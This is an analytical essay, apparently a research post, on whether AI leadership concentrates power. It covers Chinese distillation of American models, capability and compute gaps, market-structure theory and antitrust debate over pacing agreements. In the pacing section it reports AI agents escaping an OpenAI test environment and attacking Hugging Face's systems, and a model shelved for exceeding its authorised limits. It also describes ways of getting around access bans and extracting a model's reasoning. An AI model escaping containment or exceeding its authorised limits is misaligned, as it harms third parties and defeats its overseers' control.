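The model leaves out a lot. A follower that also did its own research would do better than one that only copies, and might even overtake the leader, which is impossible by copying alone. If the leader's growth rate kept rising while d stayed the same, the follower's share would keep falling instead of settling.

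In these terms, the dispute is over whether d rises with g. The most direct way for that to happen is for followers to rent the leader's AI, because anything that makes the model better at inventing also makes it better at helping them copy. A leader that withholds the model breaks that connection, though followers may still speed up with AI of their own.

### The accusations of distillation

American developers already face a version of this problem, because other companies use their commercial models to build competing ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the developers got around its ban on Chinese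 customers by buying access from resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at the same time. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it.

The requests focused on skills such as coding, using software tools and solving multi-step problems. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind an answer it had already completed, which produced reasoning that could be used to train another model. In the same month, OpenAI told members of a House committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by new and disguised methods (Defense One, 2026).

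When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Its data collection, at least, kept pace with the leader's releases. But MiniMax still had to train its own model, which takes longer and needs chips, so we can infer little from the 24 hours about how long copying takes overall.

Anthropic's evidence includes internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also competes with the firms it accuses and supports export controls, and it argued that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

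People disagree much more about how much distillation explains Chinese AI progress than about whether it happens. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design. Nobody has published a comparison that would settle this, such as the same model trained with and without the American outputs. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may stifle their own innovation and come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

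### The response and whether it worked

Anthropic wrote in its February post that "no company can solve this alone" and called for a joint response by the industry, cloud providers and policymakers. A limited joint response followed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun using the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023, to share information about attempted distillation. They agreed to help one another detect copiers, a much smaller commitment than agreeing on whom to sell to.

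Later in April, a US House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day, the White House issued a memo. It promised to promote information sharing, help companies detect unauthorised copying and work with them on ways to punish it, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). The government did not tell American companies to stop selling.

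The US government did briefly restrict sales once. In June, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable and Mythos, two models with advanced hacking abilities. The department then lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. After that, the government went back to letting each company decide which customers were safe, according to an Atlantic Council analysis. OpenAI had cut off API users linked to Alibaba in June because it suspected them of distillation.

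The threatened penalties came more slowly. A government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts what American technology they can buy. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft* (Güldoğan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table" for firms whose distillation amounted to theft. By mid-October the government had not blacklisted anyone for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

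China's government showed no sign of restricting distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but they promised nothing specific. In September several American agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The record up to October shows less coordination by American government and industry than a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described. The companies shared information but kept different rules about customers, and the government put off the penalties that would have harmed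 its relations with China.

The companies' own safeguards seem to have had some effect. Zhou describes a restriction Anthropic introduced in October that stops users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

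This is a single anonymous account, and Z.AI had other problems at the time. On November 19, a new American rule began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which the same person said could delay the model into 2027. Z.AI's progress had not stopped, though. That month it released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, and it says a new design lets this model match others about three or four times its size.

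Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects safeguards against distillation to delay intermediate releases fairly soon, and limits on computing power to have a major impact on the training of new flagship models. The effects differ because developers first train a model on enormous amounts of data, which takes a great deal of computing power, and then refine it for particular tasks. Distillation, which uses outputs from other companies' models, is most useful for the refinement.

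After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it began to distil models from Google and Meta, according to a Reuters report that Constantin (2026) relays in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. Google's terms prohibit distillation, and it had been sharing information with OpenAI and Anthropic since April, but Moonshot could apparently still use Google's models.

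As long as several companies sell models of similar quality, a copier needs only one of them to be poorly guarded. Two companies acting separately can make copying slower or more expensive, but stopping it requires every comparable seller to be equally strict. This supports Davidson's view that a country with competing AI companies needs somebody to coordinate them. It is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo, who considers a leader that is months ahead during a period of very fast progress. If Anthropic's models had been that far ahead of Google's and Meta's, Moonshot would have gained much less by switching to those companies' models, and Anthropic's own safeguards might have been enough.

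## How large the gaps between AI developers are today

The leading American models are close in quality, and first place has changed often. Epoch AI counted 17 models that reached the top of its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leader before them, held first place for 352 days, and no model since has held it for 100 days.

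The lead passed between companies more slowly than this count suggests. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's own o1, which kept it for another 98, so the company led for more than six months. By the scores in Epoch's tables, OpenAI led again from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November. These leads lasted for months but were small. In early June 2025, Google's best model was about one point behind o3, well within the margin of error.

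### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of larger gaps compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. They also roughly indicate the gap between the United States and China, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 had the highest Chinese score, 151.6, and Alibaba's best closed model scored 150.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest American score, 159.4.

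Several groups have expressed such differences as months of lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses AISI's own hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its work on the subject, includes two later results, one on hacking and one on visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

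| Published in 2026 | Source and measure | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI, general ability | Best open-weight models, January to May | 4 months |
| June | yaroslavvb, general ability | GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | 3.4 months |
| July | AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July | AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| July | AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
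| September | Epoch AI, furniture assembly | Best open-weight models | About 7 months |
| October | Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's estimate that open-weight models trail the leading model by an average of four months depends on a lenient test. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. If they had required it to have the higher score instead, the average lag would be six months.

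Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter test works. When it came out on April 20, it scored higher than any model released before Gemini 3 Pro, which appeared on November 18, so it started five months behind. By the end of May it was more than six months behind, because Epoch AI had not yet scored a better open-weight model. As a rough check on these figures, the average gap in scores was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at Epoch's estimated frontier rate of 14 points a year.

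Even the stricter figure may be too low. Epoch relies largely on public tests, and developers of open-weight models may train harder for those. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares results from public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may overstate it, however, because testers who want to keep their questions secret may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

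AISI's short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a website. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also ran longer tests in which a model attacks a simulated company network by itself. One has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading hacking model even when it was new. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates how far behind DeepSeek's model is on this test, though AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of them.

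AISI warned against inferring lags in other abilities from its hacking tests. It also said the results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. These models were also cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

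A model can be only a few months behind its competitors and still be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a GPT model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's newest model had already reached 60. Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained far behind the leading American models in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

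These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's general lag averaged three months between 2023 and October 2025 and has since risen slightly. AISI's hacking lag was 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since fallen. Epoch's October figure for hacking is higher than AISI's figure for short tasks, but the two groups use different tests, so the difference isn't evidence that the gap has widened again.

### Who has the computing power

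The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

China's actual share of AI compute is hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. That implies a total of roughly two million, not much more than OpenAI alone was using at the time. Chinese customers could also rent chips in other countries, which this estimate excludes. The American rule of November 19 now restricts such rentals.

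The gap may well widen. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper. But Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

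Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, up from 63% in early 2024. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, these figures credit rented chips to the company that owns them and leave smuggled chips out of China's total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading American developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

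| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for the top two overlap so much that either could have been first. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between frontier AI and everything else.

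### Why the models are closer than the chips

Training one competitive model takes only a small part of a large developer's chips. Epoch estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Epoch also estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about a quarter as much computation to train as GPT-4, and it scored 22 points higher. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's chips can therefore train a model close to the frontier.

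Later developers also benefit from better methods and have more to copy. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about one eleventh of the training computation, though Epoch calls its computation figure for GPT-5 speculative.

The leading AI developers use much of their compute for things other than developing models. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of America's compute isn't at the leading developers. Companies such as Google and Meta also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

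Finally, scores rise slowly as compute grows. In the data Cunningham and colleagues used, each extra point on Epoch's index goes with about 17% more training compute. At that rate, seven times the compute would add about 13 points, or 11 months of recent progress. So even if the United States used its whole compute advantage over China for bigger training runs, its lead in scores might still be less than a year. This is a very rough estimate, because training methods also improved over the period the data cover.

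However, a narrow gap in scores understates the leader's advantage. The index measures how capable one copy of a model is, but chips determine how many copies a country can run. If two countries have equally good AI but one has seven times the chips, it can run roughly seven times as many copies for research, hacking or anything else. The extra chips also let it run more experiments and earn more money. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

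A single company can keep pulling ahead in this way for only so long. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, whereas the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A company can outgrow the world's supply only while its share of the total is rising. Once that share stops rising, its compute can grow faster only if chip production speeds up.

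### What the public does not get

All of these lags are based on models that outsiders could test. As Epoch notes, leading developers sometimes hold their best models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the followers are three months further behind than the published scores suggest. Outsiders usually can't tell how long a model was used internally before its release.

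Claude Mythos Preview partly illustrates such a gap. Anthropic announced in April that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing already had access and used it to find and fix bugs before the public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AISI's testers also had access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that early access made a practical difference, although other AI models may have found some of those bugs.

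Anthropic's partners were only briefly alone in having a much better tool. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 on April 23, and AISI counts that model's jump in hacking ability, like Mythos Preview's, among the largest it has seen.

Other restrictions followed in the autumn. OpenAI decided to give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company had concluded that Astra crossed the critical threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters'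 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

Nothing in these cases points to a plan to dominate. The companies acted at different times and mostly gave safety reasons. Anthropic's restriction helped other organisations repair their software, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a product it had meant to sell. But the companies supplied these reasons themselves, and a safety restriction can also be good for business, for instance by giving favoured customers a reason to stay. Shelving a release also doesn't by itself stop a developer from using the model for its own research.

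By Hadshar's test, these gaps lean towards the emergent route, because a few organisations got the strongest tools first without anyone needing to want power over the rest. Someone still chose who got access, usually the developer, though the US government briefly overrode Anthropic in June. That choice would matter far more if the gap between private and public models grew from months of progress to years, whatever the reason for restricting access.

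### What a few months are worth

At the present pace, a lead of several months doesn't let anyone dominate. GLM-5.3 is six or seven months behind the leader on Epoch's hacking index, yet Epoch's researchers got it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In this case, the lead gives defenders a few months to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

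The same lag could become a much larger capability gap if progress sped up. A four-month lag is now a gap of about 5 points on Epoch's index. If the frontier moved ten times as fast and the followers stayed four months behind, the gap would be about 47 points, more than the whole rise of about 33 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. If the followers sped up tenfold too, the lag could shrink to about 12 days and the gap would stay at about 5 points. We can't tell from the 2026 measurements which would happen, because they all come from a period when the frontier moved at a fairly steady pace.

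## Why few firms build frontier AI, and whether they act together

A few companies in the United States and China train the most capable models. The costs of the business could keep the field small even without an agreement among them, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence*.

A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell. Epoch AI put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs. After that, copying the model costs almost nothing, and answering one more request costs little. A cost of $130 million comes to $130 per customer for a company with a million customers, but only $1.30 for one with 100 million. The company with more customers can therefore charge less than its competitors or earn more at the same price. It can also sell one model for many purposes, from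 editing letters to finding errors in computer code, so each new line of business costs it less than it would cost a newcomer.

The advantage is smaller than for ordinary software, because every new user takes up more computing power.

Customers' conversations with a model provide data for training the next one, so a popular product can improve faster. Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that if each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, learning from users can even favour the firms that are behind. Habit may matter more, since people tend to stay with the product they already use.

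Chips and skilled people are both scarce, and a company that has one finds it easier to get the other. Researchers want plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a newcomer often has to pay extra to hire people away from the leaders. Some start-ups gave up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that these start-ups had realised how few developers the market could support.

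### How many firms there is room for

John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) sets out a theory of what determines how many firms a market has. A sunk cost is money a firm can't get back if it leaves the market, such as the cost of a training run. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives a simple version of the theory, in which all firms are alike and customers spend the same total, S, whatever the price.

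Each of N firms then gets S/N in sales. In this kind of competition, where firms choose how much to produce, the share of the price left after running costs is 1/N, so more firms means thinner margins. Each firm earns S/N × 1/N, or S/N². If entering the market costs F, firms keep coming until S/N² has fallen to F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

With S at 100 and F at 1, the market has room for 10 firms. Each earns 1, which just covers its cost. If an eleventh joined, each would earn 100/121, or about 0.83, and lose money.

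| Case | S | F | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| The market grows fourfold | 400 | 1 | 20 |
| The market grows and so does the cost of competing | 400 | 4 | 10 |

The second row shows that a market has to quadruple to make room for twice as many firms. In the third row, even quadrupling isn't enough. A bigger market makes it worth spending more on a better product, and once one firm does so, the others have to follow or lose their customers. This spending uses up the extra revenue that would have supported new firms. No firm has excluded another, and none earns more than it needs to stay in business.

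The number of firms can even fall as a market grows. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, the quality race starts when the market reaches a size of 1,000 and has room for about three firms. As the market grows further, the number of firms slowly declines. Customers are still better off, because quality rises faster than price.

Some evidence for this comes from outside AI. Robinson and Chiang (1996) compared markets where technology fixes the cost of entry with markets where firms compete through advertising or research. The second kind stayed more concentrated, and market growth did less to reduce that concentration. In relatively large markets, the escalating spending could block newcomers altogether.

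AI developers compete this way. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled each year for 15 years. If F triples every year, S has to triple too to keep the number of firms constant. If S only doubled each year, a market with room for 10 firms would have room for about four after four years. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

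The formula also assumes that firms compete fairly gently on price. In Polo's (2016) survey of such models, *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, the number of firms a market can hold depends on its size, its costs, and how hard the firms compete on price. If firms undercut one another until the price only covers the cost of running the product, they have nothing left to pay for F, and a second firm offering the same product can't survive.

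According to Korinek and Vipra, many observers thought by late 2024 that AI developers' prices were close to that point. Investors were covering the difference in the hope of large profits later, so there may have been more frontier developers than customers alone could support. Several digital platforms of the early 2000s went through the same stage. After years of losses, most competitors dropped out and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

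None of this explains how a market with a few firms would end up with only one. Korinek and Vipra attribute that shift mainly to the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.

### What has kept the field open

Economic reasoning has already led people to overestimate how quickly a leader would pull away. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the market more cheaply than several. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Their 2024 revision reported that 16 developers had since produced a better model than the original GPT-4. One was xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which had a model in the top three of a popular ranking 17 months later. The revision described competition as fierce,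 though Korinek and Vipra still expected costs to push the market towards concentration.

OpenAI's technical lead shrank faster than its customer base. OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models in its own products, together had 69% of the market for generative AI at the end of 2023. Google DeepMind was second with 7%.

Prices fell quickly too. In the 20 months after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% while improving the model. The price difference between developers can be even larger, as it was between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 in AISI's hacking tests. For anyone who needs only that level of ability, access is much wider than you would guess from the number of frontier developers.

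Open-weight releases push the price of the model itself to zero. Any company with suitable chips can run an open-weight model and sell the service without having to recover training costs. Meta began releasing its Llama models when it couldn't match the leaders, and it could afford to because it earns its money from advertising. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI and Xiaomi in China and Mistral in France have also released open-weight models.

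But cheap models do more to spread the use of AI than to increase the number of firms at the frontier, and may even reduce that number. A developer can charge a high price for a new model only until a free one comes close, which recently has taken four to seven months by most measures. The quicker this happens, the less time the developer has to earn back its training costs. In the formula, S for frontier models shrinks while F stays high. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives two further reasons why open models may not spread power. The best closed models may keep their advantage, and people may need a lot of capital to profit from open ones. The second reason fits the gap between the United States and China, which is far wider in chips than in models.

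Money from competing investors has done more to keep several developers at the frontier. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, backed Anthropic. Large technology companies have a reason to fund a developer even if it loses money for years, because they don't want to depend on a competitor for their AI. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Such gains make it easier to keep investing, but they depend on investors continuing to value the developers highly.

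### Partners who are also competitors

The same investments tie the companies together. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and competes with it through Google DeepMind. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central, and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032. It also develops its own models. Microsoft was also OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when Korinek and Vipra wrote, and they warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI required its new investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals.

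These ties give some companies a reason to compete less hard, since an investor with stakes in two developers loses something when one takes business from the other. They also give a few suppliers and investors power over which developers survive. But the ties don't make the companies a single coordinated actor. For that, Alphabet would have to hold Google back for Anthropic's benefit, or hold Anthropic back for Google's. First place changes often, which suggests that the developers still try hard to beat one another.

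Developers come closer to a common plan when they cooperate on safety. They share testing methods and have committed to common thresholds for releasing models. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may go on sale. It also mentions an April ProMarket article arguing that Project Glasswing might break American competition law because Anthropic gave the consortium's members exclusive access to Mythos Preview. The members' advantage might have lasted longer if OpenAI had been part of the arrangement, but OpenAI soon sold a comparable model.

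### The proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, leading AI developers signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The same month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment during an OpenAI evaluation, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, referred to this incident in his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, he also argued that AI was now speeding up its own development and that safety research wasn't keeping pace. He wanted developers to take enough time to test and safeguard each model before they released it or used it to train the next, but he didn't ask them to stop.

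Amodei's first step was for each developer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The later steps were industry coordination on the pace of progress and then global cooperation (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver for the second step, so that competitors could discuss joint limits. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026).

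The case for a joint limit is that no developer can hold back for long by itself. Suppose every company would prefer to spend three more months testing each model. A company that did this alone would lose customers and perhaps its place at the frontier, while the risk from the others' models would remain. So each company moves faster than any of them would like. This is the quality race from Sutton's theory with a danger to outsiders added, and a binding agreement among all the companies could leave everyone better off.

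In Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated competition between developers and between states among the five most severe AI risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that it would lead to a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments continue as they are. These estimates are opinions, but the experts could revise them after reading one another's reasons.

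There is also some evidence that companies can slow down alone. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack, without an agreement. But it paused after its own systems had caused a public accident, and a pause of a few weeks sets a company back much less than permanently slower development.

### Restraint or cartel

The objection is that an agreement to slow down looks very much like a cartel. Just as competitors can charge more by jointly limiting production, they can spend less on improvement by jointly limiting it. On September 21, Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit by four subscribers to the companies' chatbots, who view the pacing plans this way and say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination began with the July statement. According to Tom's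 Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but object to doing so through "private self-serving agreements". These are still allegations, and endorsing somebody's essay is much less than agreeing to limit training.

The free-entry example shows when the incumbents would gain. Start from the last row of the table, with 10 firms that each earn 4 and spend 4. If they agree to end the quality race and F falls to 1, each keeps a profit of 3. But at that cost the market has room for 20 firms. If newcomers can get in, they will do so until the profit is gone, and the agreement will have widened the field. If something keeps them out, the original 10 keep their profits. (The example assumes that customers spend as much on the slower-improving product as they would have spent on the better one, which flatters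 the cartel.)

Whether an agreement protects incumbents therefore depends a lot on how it affects newcomers. A limit on only the largest training runs would leave smaller developers free to catch up. A requirement that every developer pay for resident evaluators and lengthy tests would add to F, and a company with billions in revenue could bear the increase more easily than a start-up. The incumbents could also write the tests to suit their own models. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, October 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though it also proposes a way to structure talks about safety.

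Ford and Stern's result partly supports the subscribers, since customers in their model gain from the quality race even when it reduces the number of firms. But the model leaves out accidents. If a faster race makes an attack like the one on Hugging Face more likely, some of the harm falls on people who never bought a subscription, and a comparison of price with quality misses it. Vipra and Korinek similarly wrote in 2023 that a more concentrated industry might take better account of safety risks because its members would be under less pressure to release models early.

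The law doesn't clearly settle the matter. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's lawyers think a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, so they advise companies to involve the government and say that Congress may need to create an exemption. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports similar fears among American competition specialists. The European Commission has already applied competition law to technical progress. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made the cars dirtier, but AI developers would argue that a pacing agreement makes their products safer.

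Companies also have little official guidance. In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines that described which kinds of cooperation between competitors were safe from prosecution. The antitrust agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when AI Central wrote.

Altman replied that developers needn't wait for an exemption to start. This is convincing for Amodei's first step, because a company can admit evaluators on its own without agreeing with its competitors about output. It is less convincing for a common speed limit, which requires such an agreement. President Trump dismissed the danger of AI taking over the world as a hoax. The voluntary White House accord of September 29 covers internal controls and outside auditors, so it is closer to Amodei's first step than to a speed limit.

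The companies could also propose a limit to a regulator and let it decide. A public rule could bind firms that had refused to join, and it would give courts and voters somebody to hold responsible. It wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because the largest developers would still lobby over the details. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study seem to have found racing easier to address than concentrated power. With practical safeguards, they still put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from the centralisation of power above 10%, but the chance from competitive dynamics no longer exceeded that level.

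### Who else has to slow down

A pacing agreement would tend to shrink its members' lead over everyone outside it. If the leaders halved their pace and followers four months behind kept their own, the followers would catch up in about eight months. In practice it would probably take longer, because followers who learn by copying would have less to copy.

So the members have a reason to hold outsiders back as well. According to Tom's Hardware, Amodei's essay explicitly mentioned slowing China's progress and widening the American lead. The state-run newspaper China Daily called the proposed arrangement a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China Daily has an obvious interest in saying so, but slowing development at home and restricting China do have opposite effects on power. The first lets followers catch up, while the second preserves or enlarges the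 lead. An agreement that combined them could make the race safer and still leave its members further ahead than they would otherwise be. The companies can refuse to sell their models to Chinese customers, but they need a government to stop chip exports.

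## Turning an AI lead into control of physical production

AI that could do any intellectual work would still need physical resources to make things. It could design a robot, but building one takes metal, motors, machine tools, electricity and, until there are enough robots, human workers. No country has most of the world's factories, mines or workers, and AI developers own almost none of the factories or mines. A leader in AI therefore has to trade with the owners, buy them out, force them to cooperate or build its own supply.

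Trade could make the leader rich and still leave others with a large share. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson pointed out that even American-designed robots would be made on European soil. Kokotajlo answered that European colonisers built factories, mines and railways on other people's land, partly through peaceful trade, and still ended up dominant. Davidson replied that, leaving force and manipulation aside, whatever American companies made in Germany would count as German output, which the German government could tax. Kokotajlo agreed that other countries would get a substantial share of the profits if the leader allowed them to tax.

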